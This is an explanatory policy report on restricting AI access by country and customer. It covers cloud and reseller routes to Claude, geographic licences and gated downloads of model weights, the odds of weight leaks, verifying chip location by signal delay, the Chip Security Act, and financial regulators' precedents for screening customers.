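Many business customers never connect to the company that developed the model. They may use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which Amazon and Google host and manage. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that its technology on these platforms normally gives it no access to customers' prompts or answers, but that it may keep and review this data for models it designates as "Covered Models". Claude Platform on AWS, by contrast, runs on systems that Anthropic operates, although customers reach it through an AWS account (Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*).

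Other customers build Claude into their own products. Usually the user's device connects to the product company's server, which sends a request to Anthropic or a cloud platform. The user's IP address goes no further than that server unless the product company chooses to pass it on.

| Route to Claude | Who normally sees the end user's IP address | Who has the end user as a customer | Who runs the model |
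| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own app | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Another company's product, built on Anthropic's API | The product company | The product company | Anthropic |
| Another company's product, built on Bedrock | The product company | The product company | AWS |

In the last row, AWS knows the product company, but Anthropic may know very little about that company or its users. If the London user's employer subscribes to the product, the only business that deals directly with the employer may be a small software firm that has never investigated a chain of shareholders.

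Anthropic relies mostly on contracts to control who gets access through its customers. Its commercial terms require customers and their users to follow its regional policy, forbid customers from giving access to people excluded by US sanctions, and ban resale without approval. Customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts. OpenAI's rule against "offering access" in unsupported countries also applies to intermediaries.

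Some intermediaries pass the country restrictions on to their own users. Knack, which sells tools for building business software, lists Anthropic's supported-countries policy among the terms for its AI features, but a contract clause depends on users reading it and telling the truth. Zed, a code editor, added a check to its service that compares a user's country with the model providers' lists and can turn the user away (*Authorize access to language model providers based on country*).

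Google may support a country through one service but not another. It tells people outside the supported countries for the Gemini API to try the same API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform. Whether they qualify there depends on the cloud business's own terms.

Policy researchers have suggested that cloud companies could do more of the checking, since they already have accounts and payment records. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for these companies to verify customers and keep records on behalf of regulators. Ansari notes that this approach suits training better than everyday use, because finished models receive huge numbers of requests, many of them generated by software. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how know-your-customer checks would operate for everyday use. These gaps leave room for resellers and false accounts, and a later section discusses their scale.

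Anthropic itself vets customers for its cybersecurity programme, including those that use Claude through a cloud platform. These organisations must apply to Anthropic directly and prove that they control the cloud account. Anthropic currently limits the programme on Bedrock, which does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, to organisations with an exemption from its data-retention rules. Botcrawl, a cybersecurity site, reports that OpenAI may also limit its more permissive cyber models on outside platforms, where it has less information about who is making a request and why.

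By default, approved organisations may use their access only on their own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval, and its own staff must operate the model and review the results before a client receives them. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw answers. It does not yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts, so it does not have to rely on resellers to identify those customers.

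## Can downloadable weights be kept within chosen countries?

American companies spent much of the 1990s trying to keep downloadable web browsers with strong encryption inside North America. Their download checks resembled those now used for some AI models.

### The browser with two versions

US law treated most encryption programs as munitions until *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), moved them to the Commerce Department's control list. Netscape, then the leading browser company, made a weaker version of its browser for export. SillyDog701's *Which encryption level of Netscape browser do I have?* records that this version used 40-bit keys, and later 56-bit ones, while the domestic version used 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker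 of the time to try them all, and each additional bit doubles the number.

In July 1996, downloading the strong-encryption version of Netscape's software required a name, address, email address and telephone number. Weinstein (1996), a Netscape employee, wrote on a mailing list that the State Department had approved this check in writing. Another subscriber, Peter Junger, found that the server rejected a Cleveland address when he entered it with a New York area code. The server apparently checked whether the answers matched each other but not whether they were true. A reply to Junger (1996) pointed out that the strong version was already on foreign download sites.

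Microsoft checked the visitor's connection instead. *Unable to Download 128-Bit Version of Internet Explorer*, a support article, explains that the server compared visitors' IP addresses and domain names with their internet provider's registration and refused the download if the details did not match. It could also refuse people behind a proxy. An IP address cannot identify a person's citizenship, although the article describes the check as a way to identify American and Canadian citizens.

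The government loosened its rules in January 2000, and Netscape extended 128-bit encryption to customers worldwide, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*. Many servers still accepted the weak export ciphers in 2015, when researchers showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

### What US law accepts as an adequate precaution

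The rule on posting encryption software online is still in force as section 734.17 of the export regulations, BIS's *Export of encryption source code and object code software*. A company can break it just by putting a controlled program on a website that people abroad can reach, which counts as an export unless the company takes "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer".

BIS specifies what those precautions should include for certain commercial products. The download system checks the address of every requesting computer outside the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom for signs that it belongs to a foreign government, such as a ".gov" or ".mil" ending. The system also warns recipients that the program is under export control, and they must confirm that they understand this and that the program is not for a government user. BIS accepts an electronic confirmation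 if it is as binding as a written one.

This is much weaker than a country filter. It blocks a French ministry's computer but not a civil servant who downloads the program at home in Paris. Other export rules still forbid supply to sanctioned countries and people, but an ordinary company in Shanghai could pass all three steps. Compliance also depends on the precautions taken by the company that puts the program online. If a recipient later posts a copy abroad, the original posting apparently still doesn't count as an export, so compliance doesn't show that the software stayed where it was meant to.

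The government was more lenient with published source code. It confirmed in the Federal Register (2000) that publicly available encryption software offered free of charge no longer needed the download checks. Published encryption source code and the programs compiled from it now fall outside the export regulations if they meet further conditions. The abandoned control on AI weights, entry 4E091, made a similar exception. Since its removal, no export rule written for weights has required developers to run such checks, and the ones they do run are mostly voluntary.

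### Open, gated and delivered weights

Many developers let anyone download their weights. The main download site, Hugging Face, hosts more than 2 million models. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, posted its Hy3 model there and on three other sites in July 2026, so a country filter on any one site would have left three other sources.

File size is only a small obstacle to downloading weights. Willison (2026), in *tencent/Hy3*, gives 598 GB for the full model and 300 GB for a compressed version. The compressed version would take less than seven hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. Running the full model is harder, because Tencent's instructions are written for eight high-memory data-centre chips.

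A developer can instead gate the download. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must then log in and share their username and email address to get the files. Approval is automatic unless the developer chooses to review each request. The developer can add questions to the form, including a drop-down list of countries, but users pick their own answers. Approval always goes to an individual, so the developer learns who employs the London user only if the form asks and she answers truthfully.

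The developer can also download a list of everyone who asked for access and can withdraw approval at any time, but withdrawing it only prevents further downloads.

The guide describes one geographic control, which blocks users in European Union countries by IP address and works only for gated models. The guide offers no equivalent for other countries and does not mention sanctions. Licences usually leave sanctions compliance to the user. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, for example, requires users to comply with trade laws.

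Weights also reach users through cloud companies. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* names a dozen partners that host or distribute its Llama models, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Customers can also bring a gated model to a cloud company themselves. To import one to the European company Exoscale, a customer supplies an access token from an approved Hugging Face user, and Exoscale then runs the model from its own stored copy (Exoscale's *Deploy gated model*). Hugging Face checked only the token's owner, at the time of approval, so any later check on who uses the copy is up to Exoscale and its customer.

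Customers run software packages from Dell Enterprise Hub on their own servers, and some of these packages fetch the weights from Hugging Face when they start. If the developer withdraws approval, the package could fail the next time it starts, though this wouldn't stop a customer who had saved the files.

### Licences that exclude places

A developer can publish weights publicly and still deny some people the right to use them. For the Llama 4 models that handle images as well as text, Meta grants no rights to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products built on the models are exempt.

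According to Meta's FAQ, someone who lives in the EU but works for a company based elsewhere may use the models at work, though not for private projects. The company may employ developers in its EU office and sell products containing the models to European customers. It may also belong to a European group, as long as its EU affiliates take no part in developing or distributing anything with the models.

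Meta first announced the exclusion in 2024 and blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Britain would get the models despite having similar data protection laws. For Llama 4, IO+'s *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* suggested that the EU's AI Act was the reason. Either way, Meta was trying to limit its own legal exposure, and a licence can do that fairly well even if Europeans have copies of the file, because Meta can say it never offered them the model.

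Tencent (2025) restricts its image generator, HunyuanImage 3.0, by where people use it. The licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids using the model or its output there. Tencent gives no reason in the licence, but the most likely one is regulation, although the United Kingdom has no general AI law.

These tests can disagree with each other, and with an address filter like the one on Hugging Face:

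| Person downloading a model for work | Llama 4 multimodal licence | EU address block | HunyuanImage 3.0 licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer in Paris employed by an American company | Permitted | Refused | Excluded |
| Engineer from a French company visiting New York | Excluded | Admitted | Permitted while there |
| The London user, connecting through Frankfurt | Permitted | Refused | Excluded |

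Blocking by IP address gives the wrong answer under Meta's licence for all three of these people, though most people are easier to classify. Meta has used such a block. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reproduces the notice that barred downloads from the EU for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2, the earlier model with the same exclusion. Oddly, the last column shows that a Chinese citizen working for a Chinese-owned firm is not allowed to use a Chinese model at her desk in London.

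Under the licence terms, country exclusions still apply when model files are passed on. Tencent's licence covers modified versions of its model and other models trained to imitate it. Anyone who distributes these must include the licence and stay within the permitted territory, and must delete the files if Tencent ends the licence for a breach. A picture generated in Singapore is unlicensed if a company's London office uses it, although Tencent claims no rights elsewhere in the licence to what users generate. Meta requires anyone who shares its models, or products built on them, to include a copy of the licence.

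Enforcement depends on finding breaches. Meta says it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what they get back. The company would probably learn of an excluded user only if that user sold a product built on the model or wrote about using it, or if someone else complained.

Both companies have since released models without these limits. The April preview of Tencent's Hy3 had territorial restrictions, but Hy3 itself came out under Apache 2.0, a common software licence that has none (VentureBeat, *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*). Tencent is even working with a South Korean company to offer the model to businesses (Tencent, 2026). In August 2026, Meta used the same licence for Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that accepts images (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026).

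### Why one leak is enough

A developer cannot recall downloaded weights the way a provider can close an account, so one careless recipient can supply them to everyone the access restrictions were meant to keep out.

Suppose a developer gives a file to n recipients, and each independently passes it on with probability q. The chance that all of them keep it private is (1 − q)^n. If q is 1% and n is 100, this is 0.99^100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that at least one recipient passes the file on.

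| Chance that each recipient passes the file on | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Chance that the file stays contained*

If a hosted model has 100 accounts, each with a 1% chance of belonging to a barred user, the chance that at least one does is 63%, the same as the chance of a leak in the example. But the provider should expect only about one such account, and it can limit the damage by finding it. The average number of mistakes is therefore a fair measure of how well the check works for accounts, whereas a check on who can download a file should be judged by the chance of no mistakes at all.

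Screening people before they download the weights has the same problem. If ten barred people apply and the check has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that it stops all ten is only 35%. Those it stops may still get a copy from someone who passed.

Real recipients are not fully independent. A hundred researchers at one careful laboratory may all be safe or all share the same weakness, so the chance that nothing leaks is higher than the formula gives. But that chance falls over time. If each recipient has a 1% risk of leaking the weights per year, the chance that none of 100 recipients has leaked them falls to about 5% after three years.

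Nobody has a good estimate of q, but models have leaked after being shared with researchers and with business customers. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. A year later, the French company Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Popular releases also have far more than 100 recipients. Hy3's page on Hugging Face showed 12,545 downloads in a month. If a gated model had 5,000 recipients and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance that none of them did would be 0.7%.

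### Closed weights in foreign data centres

A company that never offers its weights for download may still store them abroad, where it can find spare capacity or serve nearby customers faster. Anthropic's "global" setting, for example, requires a copy of the model wherever a request may run. A user's IP address has almost no bearing on whether the weights are copied elsewhere. The people best placed to copy them are the developer's own staff and those who run the building and the servers.

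The developer can protect the stored weights by encrypting them before sending them and holding the key on a separate system, perhaps in its home country. Someone who steals the disks then can't use the weights. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an administrator with full control of the machine may be able to copy them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to stop the people who run a server from copying the model weights stored on it. The processors keep part of the memory closed even to the machine's administrators. When the server starts, it sends the developer's key system a signed report of its hardware and software, and the key system releases the decryption key only if the report matches an approved setup. The developer can disable the stored copy by refusing the key at the next restart, as long as nobody has already extracted the weights. In 2025,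 academic researchers defeated several of these protections with inexpensive equipment attached to a server's memory, so a data centre still needs locks and guards.

The developer can also limit the speed of outgoing traffic, because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. At one megabyte a second, copying out a file the size of Hy3 would take about a week, which would give the developer time to notice.

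Export law is most likely to apply to staff access, because letting foreign employees handle the weights probably counts as a release of technology. A developer can require two people to approve any access to the decrypted file and let only a few people request it. It has far more control than with a public download over how many parties hold the weights and how likely each is to leak them. If ten sites each have a 0.1% chance of a leak, the chance of containment is about 99%.

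The host government is harder to guard against. It can seize the servers or order the operator to cooperate, and customer checks don't prevent that. Keeping the decryption keys in another country helps if the developer can cut off access to them in time, but servers running at that moment already hold the decrypted weights.

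## How can the location of AI chips be checked?

Owners can move AI chips by lorry, so a data centre that passed every check in January may be empty in March. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that nobody had a way to know where a chip was, or who owned it, after export.

Enforcing rules on computing power requires checking both where the chips are and who the customer is. The chips may have moved to another country even if the customer passes a check, and a Beijing company may be renting chips that are in a permitted location.

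An IP address is weak evidence of a server's location, because geolocation databases often put servers in the wrong country. The owner of the chips also chooses how they connect to the internet, so an owner under suspicion can control which IP address they appear to use.

### Measuring distance by delay

It is harder to fake the time a signal takes to travel, because nothing travels faster than light. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should use this fact to prove roughly where they are. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* adapts methods that researchers had developed to check where cloud companies keep their customers' data. In outline, the check has four steps:

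1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds, and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The owner can't prepare a reply in advance because the number is random. A relay doesn't help either, although it made the London user appear to be in Frankfurt. The relay has no key, so it must pass the number to the real chip and wait for the signature, which lengthens the delay.

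If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ v·t/2

The formula halves the time because the signal travels there and back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip with a round trip of 10 ms is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. Radio and laser links can be faster than fibre, so the strict bound uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which gives 1,500 km for the same round trip.

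Either way, the result is a maximum distance, so a short delay proves that the chip is near the landmark. A long delay doesn't prove that it is far away, because a chip in the next building could also take 10 ms to reply if the network were congested or its owner held back the answer. Any time the chip spends signing is included in the delay, so 3 ms of processing adds 300 km to the fibre bound.

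IAPS illustrates this with real network delays to Osaka from Tokyo, where a chip might be allowed, and from Shanghai, where it might not:

| Location of the chip | Round trip to Osaka | Bound at fibre speed | Bound at vacuum speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokyo | 9.33 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.48 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka. At fibre speed, the landmark can rule out Shanghai for the chip in Tokyo. At vacuum speed it falls short by about 40 km, so the chip goes unconfirmed even though it is where it should be. IAPS expects the strict bound to leave many compliant chips unconfirmed, perhaps more than half. The chip in Shanghai fails at both speeds, but this means only that its delay can't confirm it is somewhere permitted. An investigator still has to find out whether it is in China.

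### What several landmarks add

Each landmark defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them. Suppose two landmarks are 1,500 km apart and the chip is within 1,000 km of each. The circles overlap in a region 500 km wide and about 1,320 km long. A nearby landmark helps most, since the chip can't be outside the smallest circle, while twenty landmarks on other continents might add very little.

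Designers can make the circles smaller by using realistic network speeds. An unsigned outline with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests measuring delays between landmarks at known distances from each other, then fitting a curve for the greatest likely distance at each delay. This gives more useful estimates, but the curve is not a physical limit, because it is set so that only about 95% of the measurements fall below it. The outline also recommends taking about 20 measurements per landmark, using the quickest, and raising an alarm only if suspicious results continue for hours or days.

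Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested on rented machines how much the number and position of landmarks matter. With 30 widely scattered landmarks, the smallest circle around a machine in Sofia had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine of 11 false locations but not Reykjavik. (The results table lists only ten false locations, including Reykjavik.) For a machine with an Nvidia B200 chip, they got replies from 169 measuring devices around the world. The nearest had a round trip of 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of that device. The combined measurements placed the machine within 44 km of its advertised data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations.

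One of the 169 devices was discarded because its registered position was physically impossible. The estimate for an older V100 chip, whose nearest landmark gave a bound of 298 km, was within 270 km.

These are good results for cooperative machines. But the false locations in the published list are mostly very far away, such as Sydney and Buenos Aires, so the trial doesn't show that the method can distinguish two sites on either side of a border. The timed replies also came from the host computer's network connection, not from a key inside the chip.

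### Trials on AI chips and Nvidia's software

Researchers have demonstrated the signed version on Nvidia H100 chips in servers rented from Google, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call this prototype rudimentary. They think a full system could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years.

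Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. IAPS first thought that several dozen landmarks would be enough, at a total cost of under $1 million for several years. A later estimate was 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million to develop the chips' built-in software.

Nvidia has built its own version. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software that data centres install themselves. It locates chips using the security features of Nvidia's recent models and the communication delay between the chips and Nvidia's servers. The company planned to support its Blackwell generation first and was exploring support for older chips. It launched the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, and told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say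 whether it would work against smuggling (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)).

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, and that the requirement covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about as many as xAI's first Memphis cluster had when it started. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer who fails to comply. Without published error rates, it is hard to know how well the tool would work against an owner who wants to deceive it.

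### Satellites and inspectors

Satellite positioning is an alternative, and a GPS receiver can be accurate to about three metres, but the signals are too weak to rely on inside a data centre. They can also be faked, and IAPS cites researchers who produced convincing false signals with about $200 of equipment. Europe's Galileo system offers digitally signed signals, which could help near borders if owners installed antennas. The signature shows that a satellite sent the signal, but not that the antenna is near the chip.

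Inspectors can visit the building and compare serial numbers with export records. They can also find chips that are still in boxes, which network-based location checks cannot detect. However, BIS has a small budget for worldwide inspections, and companies can deceive inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors read the labels and also test whether the equipment works.

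Another proposal is to pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If an owner has diverted a share f of its chips, the chance that k requests include at least one diverted chip is about 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 20 requests, this is 88% if the owner has diverted 10% of its chips, but only 18% if it has diverted 1%. Data centres already remove broken chips, about nine in every 2,000 a year in one fleet, so a few requests would not disrupt them much.

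| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Avellar and Grunewald's rating of its effectiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed reply and delay | The chip is within a certain distance of a landmark | The chip must be running and connected | High |
| Visit to the site | The chips are in the building | Cost, and staged equipment | High |
| Random return request | The owner can produce a chosen chip quickly | Needs a register of chips and secure offices abroad | High |
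| Video inspection | The equipment appears to be in place | Staged or computer-generated pictures | Medium |
| Export documents | The paperwork is consistent | Forgery | Low |
| Satellite positioning | Where the receiver appears to be | False signals, and poor reception indoors | Not rated |

The ratings are two researchers' judgments, not test results, and Grunewald works for IAPS, which proposed the delay method. Still, his and Avellar's advice to combine methods is sensible, because cheap delay checks can run continuously and help inspectors decide where to go.

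### Where delay checks fail

The signature identifies the chip only if nobody else has its key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key, and a reply would then no longer show where the chip is. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware, and report up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Alpay and Alpay also told two chips apart every time, but the chips were different products, which is easier than recognising one B200 among thousands.

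Checking a chip's location near a border is difficult even when its key is safe. If a data centre is 100 km from a restricted country and has a landmark beside it, ruling out a move across the border requires a round trip of less than 1 ms, assuming signals travel at fibre speed. The chip may take longer than that to sign its reply. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia. South Korea and Taiwan also need many landmarks close to their data centres, while a handful might cover much of South America.

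Some chips won't respond to a location check. An owner can switch a chip off or block the landmark's messages, but chips also break down, sit in warehouses and lose their connections. If 1% of a fleet of 100,000 is out of service on an ordinary day, 1,000 chips will fail to respond without any wrongdoing by their owners. A register of where each chip should be would help regulators notice when all the chips at a site stop responding. Regulators would still need to send someone to the site, and to have a penalty for owners who won't explain.

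### The objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, opposed a legal requirement for tracking as untested and possibly unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the requirement, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's rule for cloud customers is better evidence that tracking is feasible, although it doesn't show that tracking is secure.

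The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could weaken the systems that depend on the chips. Supporters reply that the check uses a key already inside the chip and doesn't need access to the customer's data. That limits the danger, but any added software that communicates with outside servers can contain mistakes.

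Foreign customers may also distrust chips that report to an American company or agency. According to DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry group ITI was particularly worried that a draft law mentioned checking what customers run on their chips. Checking location doesn't require knowing what a chip is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a chip could even measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it is in a permitted area. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the law, argues that reliable tracking would let Washington approve more exports, but that depends on officials relaxing other controls in return.

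China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location-checking features could give the United States a back door into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this and says its chips have no kill switch. A delay check can measure a chip's distance without being able to turn the chip off. But Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting, so foreign buyers have some reason to worry that location checks could lead to stricter controls.

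### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a tracking requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. An early draft required chips to have mechanisms for "location verification". In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) offered a more flexible version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. This version required a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a country of concern.

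Exporters might satisfy this requirement with delay checks, regular inspections, or statements from a trusted company that had kept control of the chips. The Commerce Department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The June text gave the department 210 days after enactment to report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and one year to finalise them. It did not direct the department to require a kill switch, a feature that disables chips outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The department could waive the requirements under certain conditions, after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

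The Senate's defence bill included the Act by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to put the Act in the final package. Her sources said the bill had changed very little, but Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package.

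If the June deadlines survive and the President signs the bill before the end of 2026, the requirement should take effect by late 2027. It would apply to chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country from then on. Chips already installed abroad would apparently not need a new mechanism unless they moved, but the June text would let the department verify their location and ownership.

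## How do financial regulators make firms keep out customers from barred countries?

Online brokers and exchanges have had to turn away customers from certain countries since the 1990s. When a firm lets barred customers in, American regulators often publish a notice describing which control failed, who got in and what the firm paid. The law they enforce differs across parts of finance, mainly in how it treats a firm that tried to keep barred customers out but failed.

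### Securities: reasonable precautions are enough

Anyone who offers shares or other securities to the public in the United States must register the offer with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), unless an exemption applies. Websites complicated this rule, because a Dutch company that advertised shares online to Dutch investors was also showing them to Americans. In its *Statement of the Commission Regarding Use of Internet Web Sites* (1998), the SEC decided to treat an online offer as American if the seller was targeting the United States, not merely because Americans could open the page.

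Under its 1998 guidance, the US Securities and Exchange Commission generally doesn't treat a foreign seller's online offer as targeting the United States if the seller takes two precautions. The seller must display a prominent disclaimer, such as one saying the offer is only for residents of the European Union. A vague statement that the offer doesn't apply where it would be illegal isn't enough, and neither is a disclaimer that visitors can miss before reaching the offer. The seller must also have procedures reasonably designed to prevent sales to "US persons", such as asking for a postal address or telephone number before selling. Insights (2025), a journal for securities lawyers, still presented this guidance as current.

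The term "US person" comes from Regulation S, the SEC's rules on sales outside the United States, and depends on where a person lives. An American citizen who lives in London is not a US person, while a Chinese citizen who lives in New York is one, even on holiday in London. Regulation S also generally requires the buyer to be outside the United States when she places the order, or the seller to reasonably believe that she is. The London user from earlier sections could therefore buy the Dutch shares at home but not on a trip to New York.

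The SEC expected some Americans to lie about where they live. If an American gets past a seller's adequate procedures, the seller keeps its protection unless there were warning signs, such as payment from an American bank or an American tax number. A seller that sees such signs should ask for better evidence, perhaps a copy of a passport or driving licence. If it later discovers that it has sold to Americans, it may need stronger procedures for future sales.

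American companies selling shares abroad have to do more, because their shares are likely to flow back into American markets and the SEC had seen firms abuse Regulation S. They must put the offer behind a password and give the password only to people who have shown they are not US persons. The SEC mentioned software that recognises a visitor's country as one possible tool, but did not require it. It also warned that a screening page is not evidence of good faith if it includes hints on how to get past the screening.

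### Derivatives: register or keep US customers out

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, swaps and many options. A platform that lets the American public trade these contracts generally has to register with the CFTC and follow its rules for exchanges. A platform that doesn't want to register has to keep US customers out. The governing statute, the Commodity Exchange Act, doesn't list precautions that would protect a platform if some US customers get in anyway.

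Polymarket, a website where people bet on events such as elections, has tried both options. In January 2022 the CFTC found that Polymarket had been offering Americans unregistered contracts on yes-or-no questions. Polymarket paid $1.4 million, closed the markets that broke the rules and began blocking American users. The CFTC penalized Polymarket for serving Americans without registering, not for failing to block them effectively.

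In November 2024 the FBI searched the home of Polymarket's chief executive, reportedly while investigating whether Americans were still trading on the platform. The authorities closed their investigations in July 2025 without bringing charges. That month Polymarket announced that it was buying QCEX, a small exchange with a CFTC licence, for $112 million, about 80 times its 2022 penalty. The CFTC allowed brokers to bring in American customers in November 2025, and Polymarket started admitting Americans to a separate regulated service that December.

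### The EU's exception for clients who make the first approach

Who contacted whom matters under European law, but mostly doesn't under the American rules. A foreign investment firm normally needs authorisation to serve clients in the EU. Article 42 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) makes an exception if the client asks for the service "at its own exclusive initiative". The firm may not use that request to market new categories of products to the same client.

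The exception, known as reverse solicitation, is easy to abuse because a firm can ask clients to tick a box saying that they came unprompted. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, warned in January 2021 that such statements don't help a firm that did solicit the client. An IP address is of little use here because it can suggest that a client is in France, but not whether she saw an advertisement first.

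### Sanctions: liability without knowledge

Sanctions law is the strictest of these regimes. OFAC, the Treasury office that administers American sanctions, can often fine a firm that neither knew nor had reason to know that it was dealing with a barred customer. Good precautions reduce the penalty but don't remove the liability. *Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry*, which OFAC published in October 2021, explains how the office weighs them.

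All American citizens, permanent residents and companies must comply with US sanctions, and so must anyone inside the United States. Foreign firms can also be liable if they cause an American to break the rules. In 2021 the places under broad US embargo were Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Crimea. The United States added the parts of Ukraine that Russia calls the Donetsk and Luhansk People's Republics in 2022, and ended its general sanctions on Syria in mid-2025.

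China is not on this list, so neither the London user's passport nor her employer's Beijing parent would bar her from a brokerage account. That would change if the parent were a "blocked person", someone whose property Americans must freeze. OFAC publishes a list of blocked persons, but under its 50 Percent Rule, an unlisted company is also blocked if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. Two blocked persons with 25% each are enough. Anthropic's rule for Claude requires more than 50%, so a 50-50 joint venture with a blocked partner would meet OFAC's threshold but not Anthropic's. OFAC's rule counts only ownership, though OFAC advises caution with companies that a blocked person controls.

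OFAC doesn't list every company that the rule covers, so firms have to research ownership themselves, usually by buying data. Between August 2020 and November 2021, Interactive Brokers, a large American online broker, processed 18 transactions in shares of a Chinese irrigation company after OFAC had blocked the company's majority owner, a paramilitary organisation in Xinjiang. According to OFAC (2025), this happened because the broker got the ownership information late.

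### What OFAC expects of location checks

OFAC's 2021 guidance recommends that virtual currency firms block IP addresses from embargoed places and look for signs that an address is misleading. It doesn't require any particular software. A firm can compare addresses with a list of known VPN servers and flag improbable logins, such as when a user connects from the United States and shortly afterwards from Japan.

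The most demanding recommendation is that firms should use all the location information they already hold, including postal addresses, email addresses and invoices, even if they collected it for another purpose. In 2020 BitGo, which stores virtual currency for customers, settled a case in which it had recorded IP addresses at login for security but never compared them with the list of embargoed places. In 2021 the payment company BitPay settled a case in which it had screened the merchants it worked for but not their buyers, even though it sometimes had the buyers' addresses and telephone numbers.

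OFAC also suggests that firms collect nationality, residence documents and bank details, and that they allow for misspellings such as "Yalta, Krimea". A customer's refusal to update their information should count as a warning sign. A firm that finds a blocked person among its customers should check past transactions for others connected to that person.

Firms can adjust these measures to their own risks, but OFAC is harsh on firms that have none. Business Law Today notes that Bittrex, a virtual currency exchange, received a penalty of more than $24 million partly because it had no sanctions programme for two years.

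### How the controls failed

Kraken, another exchange, checked customers' locations when they signed up and screened their names daily afterwards, but it didn't block later transactions by IP address. Customers who had opened accounts outside Iran later traded, apparently from inside Iran. OFAC (2022) counted 826 such transactions between October 2015 and June 2019, worth about $1.7 million. Kraken paid $362,158.70 and agreed to spend another $100,000 on controls.

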